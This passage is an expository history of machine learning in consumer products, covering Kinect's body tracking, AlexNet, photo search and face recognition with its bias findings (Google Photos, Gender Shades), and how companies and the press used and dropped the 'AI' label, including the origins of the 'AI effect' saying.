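Here d is the pixel's distance from the camera, and u and v are offsets selected during training. If a player steps back to twice the distance, the body looks half as large, and dividing by d halves the offsets to match. One useful comparison is between the pixel and a point well above it. For a pixel at the top of the head, that point lies on the far wall, so the difference in distance is large, while for a pixel on the stomach, it lies on the chest, and the difference is close to zero.

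Training builds the tree one question at a time. It tries thousands of random offsets and thresholds and keeps the question that most reduces uncertainty, which the researchers measured by entropy:

entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p)

The sum runs over the body parts, and p is each part's share of the pixels. If four hand pixels and four head pixels reach a branch, the entropy is 1 bit. A question that sends three hand pixels and one head pixel to the left, and the rest to the right, reduces the entropy to 0.81 bits. A question that completely separates the hand pixels from the head pixels reduces it to zero, so training would use that question.

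Kinect's forest averaged the probabilities from three trees, each up to 20 questions deep. The software then looked for clusters of likely hand pixels, likely knee pixels and so on. Because the camera measured only the surface of the body, the software placed each joint a few centimeters behind its cluster.

The training pictures were mostly artificial. The researchers recorded actors dancing, kicking and driving, selected 100,000 distinct poses, and used graphics software to apply them to 15 body models with different clothes and hairstyles. The software also labeled each pixel with the body part it belonged to, so nobody had to do this by hand. Training on a million of these images took about a day on 1,000 processor cores.

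The finished program ran at 200 frames a second on the Xbox 360's graphics chip, far faster than the camera's 30. Shotton and colleagues scored estimated joint positions from 0 to 1, rewarding those within 10 centimeters of the truth and penalizing false ones. Their most accurate method scored 0.91 on real images of upper bodies and 0.73 on harder artificial ones, but it ran at about 50 frames a second on a desktop computer. The Xbox version used a quicker way to locate joints and scored 0.68 on the artificial images. Crossed arms could confuse the software because they barely change the measured distances.

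Kinect brought body tracking to millions of households without using a neural network. It sold about eight million units in its first 60 days, an average of 133,333 a day, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest-selling gaming peripheral*. Reisinger (2017), in *Microsoft Has Finally Killed the Kinect Xbox Sensor*, put total sales at 35 million and attributed its end to a lack of interest from game developers.

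### What changed in 2012

Neural networks came back into use for photographs through ImageNet, a research collection of labeled pictures. In its annual contest, software had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog. The contest allowed five guesses per photograph, and the top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network, the type that Bell Labs had used to read checks. Their entry, later named AlexNet, averaged the predictions of seven networks and had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent. The runner-up used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2 percent. A single network from the Toronto group had an error of 18.2 percent, which would still have won. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional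 Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their original paper, also reports an error of 17.0 percent on pictures from the 2010 contest.

The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, about a thousand times as many as the check reader LeNet-5, so it needed far more examples and arithmetic to train. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million examples. Two graphics cards made for video games, which could do many multiplications at once, completed the training in five to six days.

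Krizhevsky and colleagues also used units that pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The squeezing curve in the first spam example has a steepness of at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies each correction by this steepness at every layer. Over seven hidden layers, this alone would shrink a correction by a factor of at least 16,000. The new units do not shrink corrections when they are active. To keep the network from memorizing its examples, the researchers trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and randomly switched off half the units in two layers at each step.

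Progress was quick after that. By 2015 a network from Microsoft had cut the top-5 error in the contest to 3.6 percent.

### Photo search and face recognition reach the public

In May 2013, Google (2013) announced that people could search their own pictures for things like a friend's wedding without labeling them first. Rosenberg (2013) explained in *Improving Photo Search* that Google had built networks like the Toronto team's and found that they had double the average precision of the other methods it had tried. Google bought the rights to the technology and launched the service a little over six months after the contest. By comparison, neural translation took about two years to get from the first research systems to Google Translate.

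Google began with about 2,000 categories that people often used as labels and kept the 1,100 that the network recognized most precisely. It trained the network on 5,000 pictures per category from the web, where a flower, for example, usually fills the frame. The network still worked on casual snapshots, in which the flower might be one object among many. It even recognized fairly abstract categories, such as "kiss" and "meal".

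Rosenberg also found the network's errors more reasonable than those of older systems. The network mistook a donkey for a dog and a banana slug for a snake, while an older system might mistake a tree for a dog. Google brought this kind of search to a much larger audience in May 2015 with Google Photos, which offered free unlimited storage and could group pictures by the faces in them.

In 2014, Facebook's researchers described DeepFace, a neural network for recognizing faces that was trained on 4.4 million pictures of about 4,000 Facebook users. It correctly judged whether two celebrity photographs showed the same person 97.35 percent of the time, compared with 97.53 percent for people. Facebook mainly used face recognition for a different task, suggesting names for the people in photographs.

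Identification is harder because every extra face adds another chance of a false match. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. A thief then has a 0.01 percent chance of unlocking a stolen phone with their own face. If a social network compares a stranger in a snapshot with the user's 300 friends, it will find a false match about 3 percent of the time. A search of a million people would return about 100 false matches.

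Apple's Face ID, which unlocked the iPhone X from November 2017, had the easier task of verification and better pictures. Apple had earlier bought PrimeSense, the company behind the first Kinect's depth sensor. The phone projected more than 30,000 infrared dots onto the face and measured its shape. Neural networks converted the measurements into a list of numbers, which the phone compared with the owner's. Apple said a random stranger had less than a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking the phone, but warned that the chance was higher for twins, siblings and children under 13.

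### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a friend in an album labeled "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. A Google engineer replied within hours, and the company apologized and promised a fix.

Comparing Black people to apes is a racist insult with a long history, but Google's quality measures did not account for this. A classifier treats all wrong labels alike unless its designers specify otherwise, so this error counted the same as labeling a donkey a dog. Two former employees later told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few pictures of Black people. Flickr, another photo service, had also tagged a picture of a Black man "ape" a month earlier.

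Google responded by dropping the label. In January 2018 Wired tested Google Photos with more than 40,000 pictures and found that it recognized many animals but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked "gorilla" after the 2015 incident. When The New York Times repeated the test in 2023, Google Photos still could not find gorillas, and neither could Apple's photo app.

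Blocking the word guaranteed that the insult would not recur and only slightly inconvenienced people with photos from zoos. It did not make the network better at recognizing dark-skinned people, and users could not tell whether Google had also improved the network.

### Error rates in "Gender Shades"

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, which measured how often three commercial services were wrong when they guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

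Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so an overall score could hide errors on darker ones. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden and classified each face by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, and the last column of the table shows their results.

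| Service | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

IBM's service misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men, a difference that its overall error rate of 12.1 percent doesn't show. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. The test used official portraits, which are clear and well lit, so ordinary snapshots might well produce more errors.

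IBM replied that it was about to release a new version, and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women in its own similar test. The repeat test found a rate almost five times as high. Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data and cut errors for people with darker skin by up to 20 times, which roughly fits the independent result.

The three companies could have prepared for the repeat test, because it used the same portraits. Raji and Buolamwini therefore also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31 percent and Kairos's was 23 percent. These rates suggest that public criticism, more than general technical progress, prompted the other three companies to improve. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from recognizing a person, and that the researchers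 had not tested its latest version.

*Gender Shades* was often cited in news reports as a study of face recognition, which, as Amazon correctly said, is a different task. In 2019 a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found gaps in recognition too when it tested 189 programs on more than 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many programs falsely matched two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as two white people. The gaps varied widely between programs, and some of the most accurate identification programs had no measurable difference in false matches. Several programs from China did not have a higher false match rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is a likely cause.

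Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the gender-guessing feature altogether.

### Facebook's face tagging and the Illinois lawsuit

Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions in the United States in December 2010. When a user uploaded a picture, the software detected the faces, converted each into a list of numbers and compared it with stored templates of the user's friends. If one matched, Facebook suggested that friend's name. Users had supplied the training examples by manually tagging one another. The feature predated DeepFace, so its early versions must have used another method, but The New York Times reported that DeepFace powered it by 2021.

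Facebook switched the feature on by default. An Illinois law from 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and lets individuals sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Three Illinois users sued in 2015. Facebook argued that they had suffered no real harm, but in 2019 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead on behalf of millions of people in the state. Facebook offered $550 million to settle, and raised the offer to $650 million after the judge questioned whether the first was enough. The judge approved the settlement in February 2021, with at least $345 for each of the nearly 1.6 million people who had filed claims.

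The case was about making the templates without consent, so even a tagging system that never suggested a wrong name would have broken the law.

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned face recognition on, and some lost useful functions, such as picture descriptions for blind users that named the people shown. Meta deleted the templates but kept the DeepFace software. In 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the face recognition system.

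### Photo recognition in 2025 and 2026

Photo search no longer depends on a fixed list of categories. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a phrase. Training brings the lists for a picture and its caption close together and pushes mismatched ones apart. A search program can then compare any phrase with any picture. On ImageNet, CLIP was about as accurate as a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled examples, although CLIP had used none of them.

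A wider vocabulary did not stop models from labeling people as animals. When OpenAI tested CLIP on portraits of people with labels such as "gorilla" and "animal" among the options, the model assigned one of these labels to about 14 percent of the pictures of Black people and less than 8 percent of those of every other group. A product can still leave such labels out, but with free-form search its designers have to anticipate the phrases people might type, rather than delete entries from a list of 1,100.

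Google has added its general model Gemini to Google Photos so that people can ask what they ate on a trip or which campsite they stayed at. It paused the rollout in June 2025 because of complaints about speed and quality. When Google resumed the rollout later that month, the app used its older neural-network search for simple requests such as "dogs" and Gemini for harder ones.

Identification has become very accurate on good photographs. In a NIST test that NEC publicized in 2025, the company's software searched among 12 million people and failed to find the right one 0.07 percent of the time. Companies have also brought face recognition back to consumer products. Meta resumed using it in 2024 to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to let people back into locked accounts. In December 2025 Amazon's Ring doorbells began to name familiar visitors, except in Illinois and Texas,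 where the law is strict. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a smart glasses feature that would identify people the wearer looks at.

MERL, the Mitsubishi Electric laboratory where Jones still works, describes the Viola-Jones detector as the first face detector to run in real time on a standard processor. The laboratory also lists Jones among the 2026 fellows of the engineering society IEEE.

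## What makers and the press called these systems

Nikon sold its face detector as "Face-priority AF", Mitek described its check software as character recognition, and Google credited machine learning with keeping spam out of Gmail. All three could have said "artificial intelligence", a term researchers had used since the 1950s. Whether a company chose that term depended on what people took AI to mean at the time and on the field's reputation. The periods in the table are approximate.

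| Period | Usual names for learned systems | What "AI" mostly meant |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Pattern recognition, adaptive systems | At first, both neural networks and programs that reason with symbols |
| 1970s | Pattern recognition | Programs that reason with symbols |
| 1980s | Neural networks | Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human experts |
| 1990s | Neural networks, statistical methods | A mixture of approaches in an unfashionable field |
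| 2000s | Machine learning | Robots and game-playing programs, among other things |
| 2010s | Machine learning, big data, deep learning | Increasingly, learned systems |
| Since 2022 | AI | Chatbots and image generators above all |

### How neural networks dropped out of AI

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In its opening lines, reprinted 50 years later in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote that they planned to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. McCarthy later said he chose the name partly to avoid association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that the proposal also listed "neuron nets", so AI originally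 included neural networks.

By the 1980s, AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had centered the field on the idea that brains and computers both work by processing symbols. Many people who built learned systems worked in engineering schools. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition had largely been a separate research community since the 1950s. Widrow's group, for example, called its telephone work adaptive filtering. Because these engineers belonged to another field, they had no need to avoid the AI label.

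Whether speech recognition was called artificial intelligence depended on who funded it. The US defense research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, funded it as AI in the 1970s. IBM also worked on speech recognition but, according to Haigh, did not think of Jelinek's group as doing AI. The Bakers took part in both efforts before they founded Dragon, so only part of the work behind their dictation software had been considered AI.

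### The AI winter

In the 1980s AI became a business for the first time, and its main product was the expert system. At a conference in 1984, two leading researchers warned that enthusiasm for AI had gone too far. They described a chain reaction, like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders. In 1987 the market for specialized AI computers collapsed.

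In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the change as brutal. Investors stopped funding AI startups, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Some corporate development groups continued under other names, and in the 1990s the industry sold the basic idea of the expert system again as "business logic". Universities changed less, and Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared, though research grants became harder to get.

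The software that had disappointed its buyers consisted mostly of hand-written rules, but it hurt the reputation of anything called AI. HNC began selling Falcon in 1992 and NCR put a neural network into its check readers in 1996, when AI was close to its least fashionable. Sellers of such products had little to gain from calling them AI.

Neural network researchers also kept their distance from mainstream AI because it was still attached to logic. As a student in 1994, Haigh helped write a profile of the AI group at Manchester University. The group's professor described AI as mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three islands of success, the most recent being neural networks. One of the professor's colleagues was so committed to logic that he wanted AI to stand for "automated inference". Neural network specialists built their own institutions, including the Conference on Neural Information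 Processing Systems, which began in 1987 and by the 2010s was much larger than the main American AI conference. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help select its papers, but few were interested.

John Markoff reported in The New York Times in October 2005 that, at AI's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". At least some of the renaming was therefore deliberate, though Markoff gave no numbers and the low point had already passed when he wrote. More specific names could also acquire a bad reputation. In 2007 the entrepreneur Alex Castro told The Economist that "voice recognition" put investors off just as "artificial intelligence" did, because both terms reminded them of systems that had not worked as promised.

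"Machine learning" had no such history with investors, and it became the usual name. "Big data" and "deep learning" followed. The linguist Yorick Wilks had called IBM's statistical approach to language "big data, small program", a phrase Haigh prefers because it also conveys that less code was written by hand. Hinton's term "deep learning" refers to the many layers of a network. A chart in a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM shows that during the 2010s "machine learning" overtook both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science" in how often it appeared in print.

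### Why customers might not notice

Customers could also overlook a learned system, regardless of AI's reputation, because it improved a function they already used and had no screen or button of its own. The owner of a modem with an adaptive equalizer, for example, noticed only that the modem was faster.

Makers often named a product after its task and left out the method, as Mitek did with "character recognition". Customers of a bank that used Mitek's software saw only the bank's own app.

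Secrecy also played a part, though probably a smaller one. Gmail's engineers limited what they revealed about the spam filter so that spammers could not adapt their messages, but Google announced on a public blog that the filter used a neural network. In their 1994 survey, Widrow, Rumelhart and Lehr complained that companies kept the details of most neural networks secret, but the three still knew enough about these systems to list them.

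The fourth reason is that people dealt with the failures out of sight. When postal software could not read an address, a keyer at a remote encoding center typed it in, and the recipient had no way of knowing. Law argues that Bell Labs' language helped hide such work. In 1991 Chris Burges, a researcher there, told a trade magazine about efforts to "incorporate contextual analysis" into reading envelopes, which Law takes as a euphemism for clerks correcting the system's errors. That may be unfair to Burges, since software can also use context, for example by checking a ZIP code against a list of streets. Mistakes that nobody caught could become news, as Google Photos' "Gorillas" album did in 2015.

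### Comparisons with the brain

The press reported on Bell Labs' neural networks as the lab developed them. Law collected press reports from as early as 1987, when the Financial Times described a Bell Labs chip that "mimics the way some brain cells retrieve information". That year the Dallas Morning News also reported on a chip for performing tasks "like the human brain". In 1991 a writer for R & D Magazine wrote that neural networks "think like you and me". In 1993 the San Francisco Chronicle forecast that chips would become ten thousand times more intelligent and begin to approach the complexity of the brain.

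The researchers encouraged such comparisons. In a paper for the first Neural Information Processing Systems conference, John Denker and colleagues called the brain an "organic computer". The group wrote that some filters in its digit-reading network were remarkably similar to feature detectors in animal vision. It also named a method for removing surplus weights "optimal brain damage". But in 1989 Denker criticized the "beltway bandits" who promoted neural networks as a general problem solver.

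Most of this publicity was about chips and laboratories. The Financial Times reported in 1987 that Bell Labs was imitating brain cells, but the group's check reader went into service nine years later. By then few bank customers would have had reason to connect it with the earlier report.

Some newspapers described commercial uses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain*, from November 1988, reported on Adaptive Decision Systems, a small Massachusetts company that had trained a network on 5,000 credit applications labeled with whether the borrower had defaulted. The company's president said the network made mistakes much less often than people who relied on judgment. Thomas Knight, a computer scientist at MIT, raised an objection that lenders still face. He said that if the government stopped letting borrowers deduct mortgage interest from their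 taxes, nobody could change the relevant rule in the network, because no single part of it calculated what a borrower could afford.

The same article described a 30-year contest for money and graduate students between "connectionists", who modeled the brain, and "symbol processors", who modeled the mind. It treated both as branches of AI, so neural networks were competing with the dominant branch. Elsewhere the boundary was less clear. *Artificial Intelligence*, an issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, included the essays "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain" and "Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence". The first title presents two ways to do AI, but the second could be read as naming two separate fields. In 1991, Marvin Minsky complained that the popular press wrote as though neural networks and AI research were in conflict, which he found strange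 because he considered them parts of the same enterprise. A newspaper reader at the time could have believed that neural networks were a new kind of AI or an alternative to it.

### Deep Blue, Watson, Siri and AlphaGo

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM promoted the match heavily, including on a website with up-to-the-minute results, but it hardly mentioned AI there. In the site's frequently asked questions, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. The press used the term anyway, and The New York Times reported that pundits were calling the match another milestone for AI. Deep Blue relied mainly on searching huge numbers of moves, so it was not primarily a learned system.

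IBM took the opposite approach with Watson, a computer that beat human champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM branded Watson as artificial intelligence, although it worked by finding phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the question. IBM had earlier kept its speech group outside AI and denied that its chess computer was AI. The recovering reputation of the term "AI" is a more likely explanation for this change than differences between the machines, since the speech recognizer and Watson both depended on statistics from large collections of text.

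In 2011 Apple introduced Siri as an "intelligent assistant" and made it a main selling point of the new iPhone. In March 2016 AlphaGo, which Google's subsidiary DeepMind built using neural networks, beat the Go master Lee Sedol.

These four examples show that AI did not always arrive unnoticed. But three of them were contests, so reporters had a date, an opponent and a winner to write about, which a spam filter doesn't provide. Siri was more like the products in earlier sections because people used it every day, but it had a name and a voice, and Apple advertised the assistant rather than the hidden Markov models that recognized users' speech.

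### Thirty years of The New York Times

The best measurement of press coverage comes from Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected every New York Times article published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than three million in all, and kept only the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 of them.

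Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated on five-point scales how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs with low relevance ratings, counted the articles that remained, and divided each year's count by the total number of articles that year.

AI coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not establish why it rose, but they note that the rise followed new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting on the long-term future of AI. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Worry about a lack of progress peaked in 1988. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled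 since the 1980s.

The figures on particular worries are less reliable than the overall counts. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label even if only one of the three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, 81 percent of the labels were correct. Requiring two votes would have removed all the errors, but also 41 percent of the correct labels. The fear of losing control appeared in only 231 places in 30 years.

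The study also lists some of the newspaper's subject keywords most closely associated with AI in each period. The table gives a selection.

| Period | Keywords associated with AI articles |
|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | voice, speech, automation, space weapons |
| 1990–1994 | handwriting, translation, science fiction |
| 1995–1999 | chess, computer games, Mars |
| 2000–2004 | vacuum cleaners, drones, virtual reality |
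| 2005–2009 | voice recognition systems, search engines, games |
| 2010–2015 | driverless vehicles, computer vision, doomsday |

Speech, handwriting and translation all appear among the keywords before 1995, so the newspaper connected these tasks with AI, in some cases years before most readers could buy a product that did them well. The evidence is thin, because a keyword had to appear in only two AI articles to qualify. Spam and credit cards are missing, but Fast and Horvitz published only a sample of the keywords.

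The study found only articles that contained one of its three search terms, which is a more serious limitation for the question of quiet use. An article about how a neural network caught card thieves would not count unless it also mentioned AI or robots. The low point in 1995 could mean that the newspaper wrote less about such systems, or that it wrote about them under other names. Haigh's history makes the second explanation plausible for at least part of the decline. To separate the two, researchers would have to repeat the count with terms such as "neural network", "speech recognition" and "machine learning".

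### The return of the AI label

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, adopted the label "AI" prominently in April 2016, when he told shareholders in *This year's Founders' Letter* that computing would move "from mobile first to an AI first world" (Pichai, 2016). The magazine CIO noted that he had also promoted AI on an earnings call the week before, and that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had recently made big bets on it. In May 2017 Pichai announced that the shift was under way and that a new organization, Google.ai, would unite the company's AI projects.

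In the 2016 letter, Pichai credited "machine learning and AI" with voice search, translation, spam filtering and the ability to find hugs in a photo collection. Google Translate did not yet use neural networks in April 2016, so he was applying the AI label to a service that Google had introduced as statistical translation ten years earlier. His next paragraph, about AlphaGo, linked these services to a victory that had just been in the news. Further on in the letter, he wrote that Google had invested in AI "from the very beginning".

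Haigh, a historian, argues in Communications of the ACM that neural network specialists returned to the name "artificial intelligence" after years of building new brands because everyone knows it from books, films and games, while "machine learning" sounds technical. He adds that the older name makes predictions of superhuman machines seem more plausible, which suits the people raising money to build them. This interpretation would be hard to prove, but Google's choice of words fits it. Google's 2017 announcement, *Making AI work for everyone*, uses "AI" in its title and opening paragraphs, and "machine learning" only after a joking warning of "geeky stuff ahead".

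When Pichai wrote his letter, AI coverage in The New York Times had been growing for more than six years. Google was adopting a word that journalists were already using more often, which suggests that companies were not the only cause of its spread. Many researchers took longer to accept it. Wooldridge wrote that many machine learning experts would be surprised and possibly irritated to have their work called AI. Haigh comments that this was no longer true when Wooldridge's book came out in 2021.

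After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, companies extended the "AI" label further back, to older products of their own. In September 2023 Google published a list of its ten biggest AI moments, which started with a spelling corrector for web searches from 2001 and the launch of Google Translate in 2006. A month later it announced that Gmail's "AI-powered defenses" stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. It had claimed the same rate in 2019, when it described the filter as using machine learning. FICO has also explained Falcon's reason codes, which date from the early 1990s, under the title "Explainable AI".

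These systems fit most broad definitions of AI, but the new label makes the history misleading. A reader of Google's list might assume that people in 2006 knew Google Translate as an AI product. Everyday use of the term has meanwhile narrowed. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that when somebody at his university mentions artificial intelligence, they almost certainly mean systems that generate text or pictures.

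## The claim that working AI stops being called AI

AI researchers say that so many products went without the label because a program stops counting as AI once it succeeds. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) called this "the AI effect" and said, for example, that once handwriting recognition became a useful product, people decided it had never been AI. The article also listed dictation, mail sorting, and the neural networks that looked for fraud at nine of the top ten US credit card companies. Its claim that everything on the list had once belonged to AI research goes too far, because the list includes aircraft autopilots, which came from control engineering and are older than the term "artificial intelligence".

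### Who said it

The most quoted version is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", which several books credit to John McCarthy. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, found that three of these books relied on the same 2012 article. The earliest source O'Toole could find was from October 2011, the month McCarthy died. Its author, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, says in *John McCarthy* that he heard the remark in person, so the attribution depends on his memory alone.

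McCarthy was not the first to express the idea. In 1971 the British AI researcher Donald Michie credited a colleague, Bertram Raphael, with the remark that AI was a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. Under that definition, a problem stops being AI once it is solved.

Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* gave "Tesler's Theorem" as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The computer scientist Larry Tesler complained that this misquoted him. He wrote in *CV* that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970. Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, whereas Tesler was describing people who think intelligence is uniquely human and therefore deny that anything a machine or an animal can do counts as intelligence. But Tesler's page dates from decades later, and the earliest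 example of this wording in O'Toole's list is from 2017.

Pamela McCorduck also wrote, in her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it was not thinking. The 2004 edition makes the separate point that other fields absorbed AI's successes and left AI researchers with the unsolved problems.

Rodney Brooks of MIT told Wired in March 2002 that "every time we figure out a piece of [AI], it stops being magical". In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN that "once something becomes useful enough and common enough it's not labeled AI anymore".

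Some of these sayings may have started as jokes about failure. People were already saying "If it works, it isn't AI" in 1984, during the boom in expert systems. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, drew on more than twenty interviews about AI companies of the 1980s. So many of these companies failed that people in the business said they would no longer call even a successful program AI. The saying could be a complaint that critics never give AI credit or, equally, an admission that AI seldom worked.

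### Three claims in one

These remarks combine three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Made by | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity: people drop the label once a technique works and is common | McCarthy, Bostrom | The same kinds of people call a system AI when it is new but not later, while they go on using the term for newer systems |
| Mechanism: people deny that a program is intelligent once they see how it works | Brooks | People who get an explanation of the program rate it as less intelligent than people who don't |
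| Departure: successful subfields leave AI and take the credit with them | McCorduck in 2004 | The work began inside AI, and its later practitioners no longer connect it with AI |

Tesler's remark and McCorduck's 1979 remark resemble the mechanism claim, but a critic can object to a machine's success without knowing how the machine works.

A decline in the use of the label doesn't show that familiarity caused it. Suppose 40 percent of newspaper articles about chess programs call them AI in one decade and 20 percent do in the next. If newspapers also use the term half as often for brand-new programs, it has gone out of fashion generally. Such a general decline is plausible. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) notes in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that researchers kept working on speech, text and images during the AI winters, often without calling their work AI.

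### Character recognition

Character recognition was called AI at first. The software engineer David Parnas recalls in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM) that it was a popular topic in early AI research and courses. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) lists it among the field's promising early results.

The best testimony for the familiarity claim comes from the AI researcher Roger Schank, who wrote in *Where's the AI?* (1991) that most people no longer considered optical character readers to be AI because "they worked". He gave three explanations. People get used to what a computer can do. They also expect AI to model human intelligence, which a character reader does not do. And most of the labor that turns a prototype into a reliable product is ordinary software engineering, which does not feel like AI even to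 the programmers. Schank's own company spent about thirty person-years on a program that read banks' money-transfer messages. Its programmers had to work through many details, such as the abbreviations of bank names, and they too asked where the AI was.

Schank described a change within his own field but gave no figures, and other evidence suggests the change was incomplete. His reference list includes an article on character recognition from a 1987 encyclopedia of AI. Handwriting was also among the keywords associated with AI articles in The New York Times between 1990 and 1994.

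The AI label had also largely been applied to the task rather than to the technique that eventually worked. Parnas's teachers told students to ask people how they distinguish an 8 from a B and to turn the answers into rules. The rules consistently failed. The programs that later read checks and envelopes learned from examples, and many researchers who worked that way belonged to the separate field of pattern recognition. This also weakens the claim that successful work leaves AI, because much of this work had never been part of it.

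### Speech recognition

IBM's speech group did not think of its work as AI, so its recognizers cannot be used to test the claim that AI loses that label once it becomes familiar. Only the work that the US defense research agency funded as AI can be used for that. Voice recognition was still among The New York Times' AI keywords between 2005 and 2009, years after dictation software had reached home computers. This is weak evidence that familiarity did not remove the label.

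In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hawley suggests that many people may have stopped thinking of speech-to-text as AI because phones now do it so well. This is plausible, but Hawley cites no survey.

Schank's paper gives a clearer example of someone declining to call a program AI. When he arrived at Yale in 1974, people told him that a junior colleague was in AI. The colleague had written a program that recognized the spoken numbers from one to ten. After learning that it compared each sound with a stored prototype of each number, Schank decided that it was not AI, because the method was unlikely to work for every word in the language.

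Familiarity cannot explain this judgment, because hardly anybody had used such a program in 1974. The mechanism claim fits it better, although Schank was asking whether the method would generalize, not whether it seemed magical. By 1991 he was also less certain about the method's limits. He conceded that a program might really store every English word and compare each sound with them, and he left open whether that would be AI.

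### Chess

In 1991 Schank wrote that toy stores sold chess programs and nobody claimed the programs were AI. Six years later the press described Deep Blue as a milestone for AI, even though IBM denied that Deep Blue used any. *Winning car needs no driver*, a news story from some years later, still called Deep Blue a famous AI system and reported that AI experts "grouse" that people no longer consider their successes to be AI.

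Journalists therefore kept using the label after researchers had dropped it. Schank thought the researchers' reasons were subtler than the popular saying suggests. They had studied chess because they hoped it would show how people solve problems in general. Programs beat good players by searching quickly through huge numbers of moves, but researchers learned nothing from this about how people solve problems, so they concluded that such programs were not AI.

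Chess is a poor example of the departure claim because it did not become part of another science. O'Toole mentions a better example, symbolic mathematics. Early AI researchers wrote programs to factor polynomials and solve integrals, and made so much progress that the work became part of the study of algorithms.

### Spam filters

Spam filters came to be called AI after they were familiar, whereas the familiarity claim predicts that they would lose the label. Graham did not consider his filter AI in 2002, and Google began calling Gmail's filter AI only after people had used it daily for more than a decade.

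The departure claim fits spam filtering better. Sahami and colleagues presented their naive Bayes spam filter in 1998 at a workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, so at least part of the research was done within AI. The products that followed were not called AI. But machine learning got the credit, and many people now consider it a branch of AI, so any loss of credit for AI was temporary.

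### What happens when people see the mechanism

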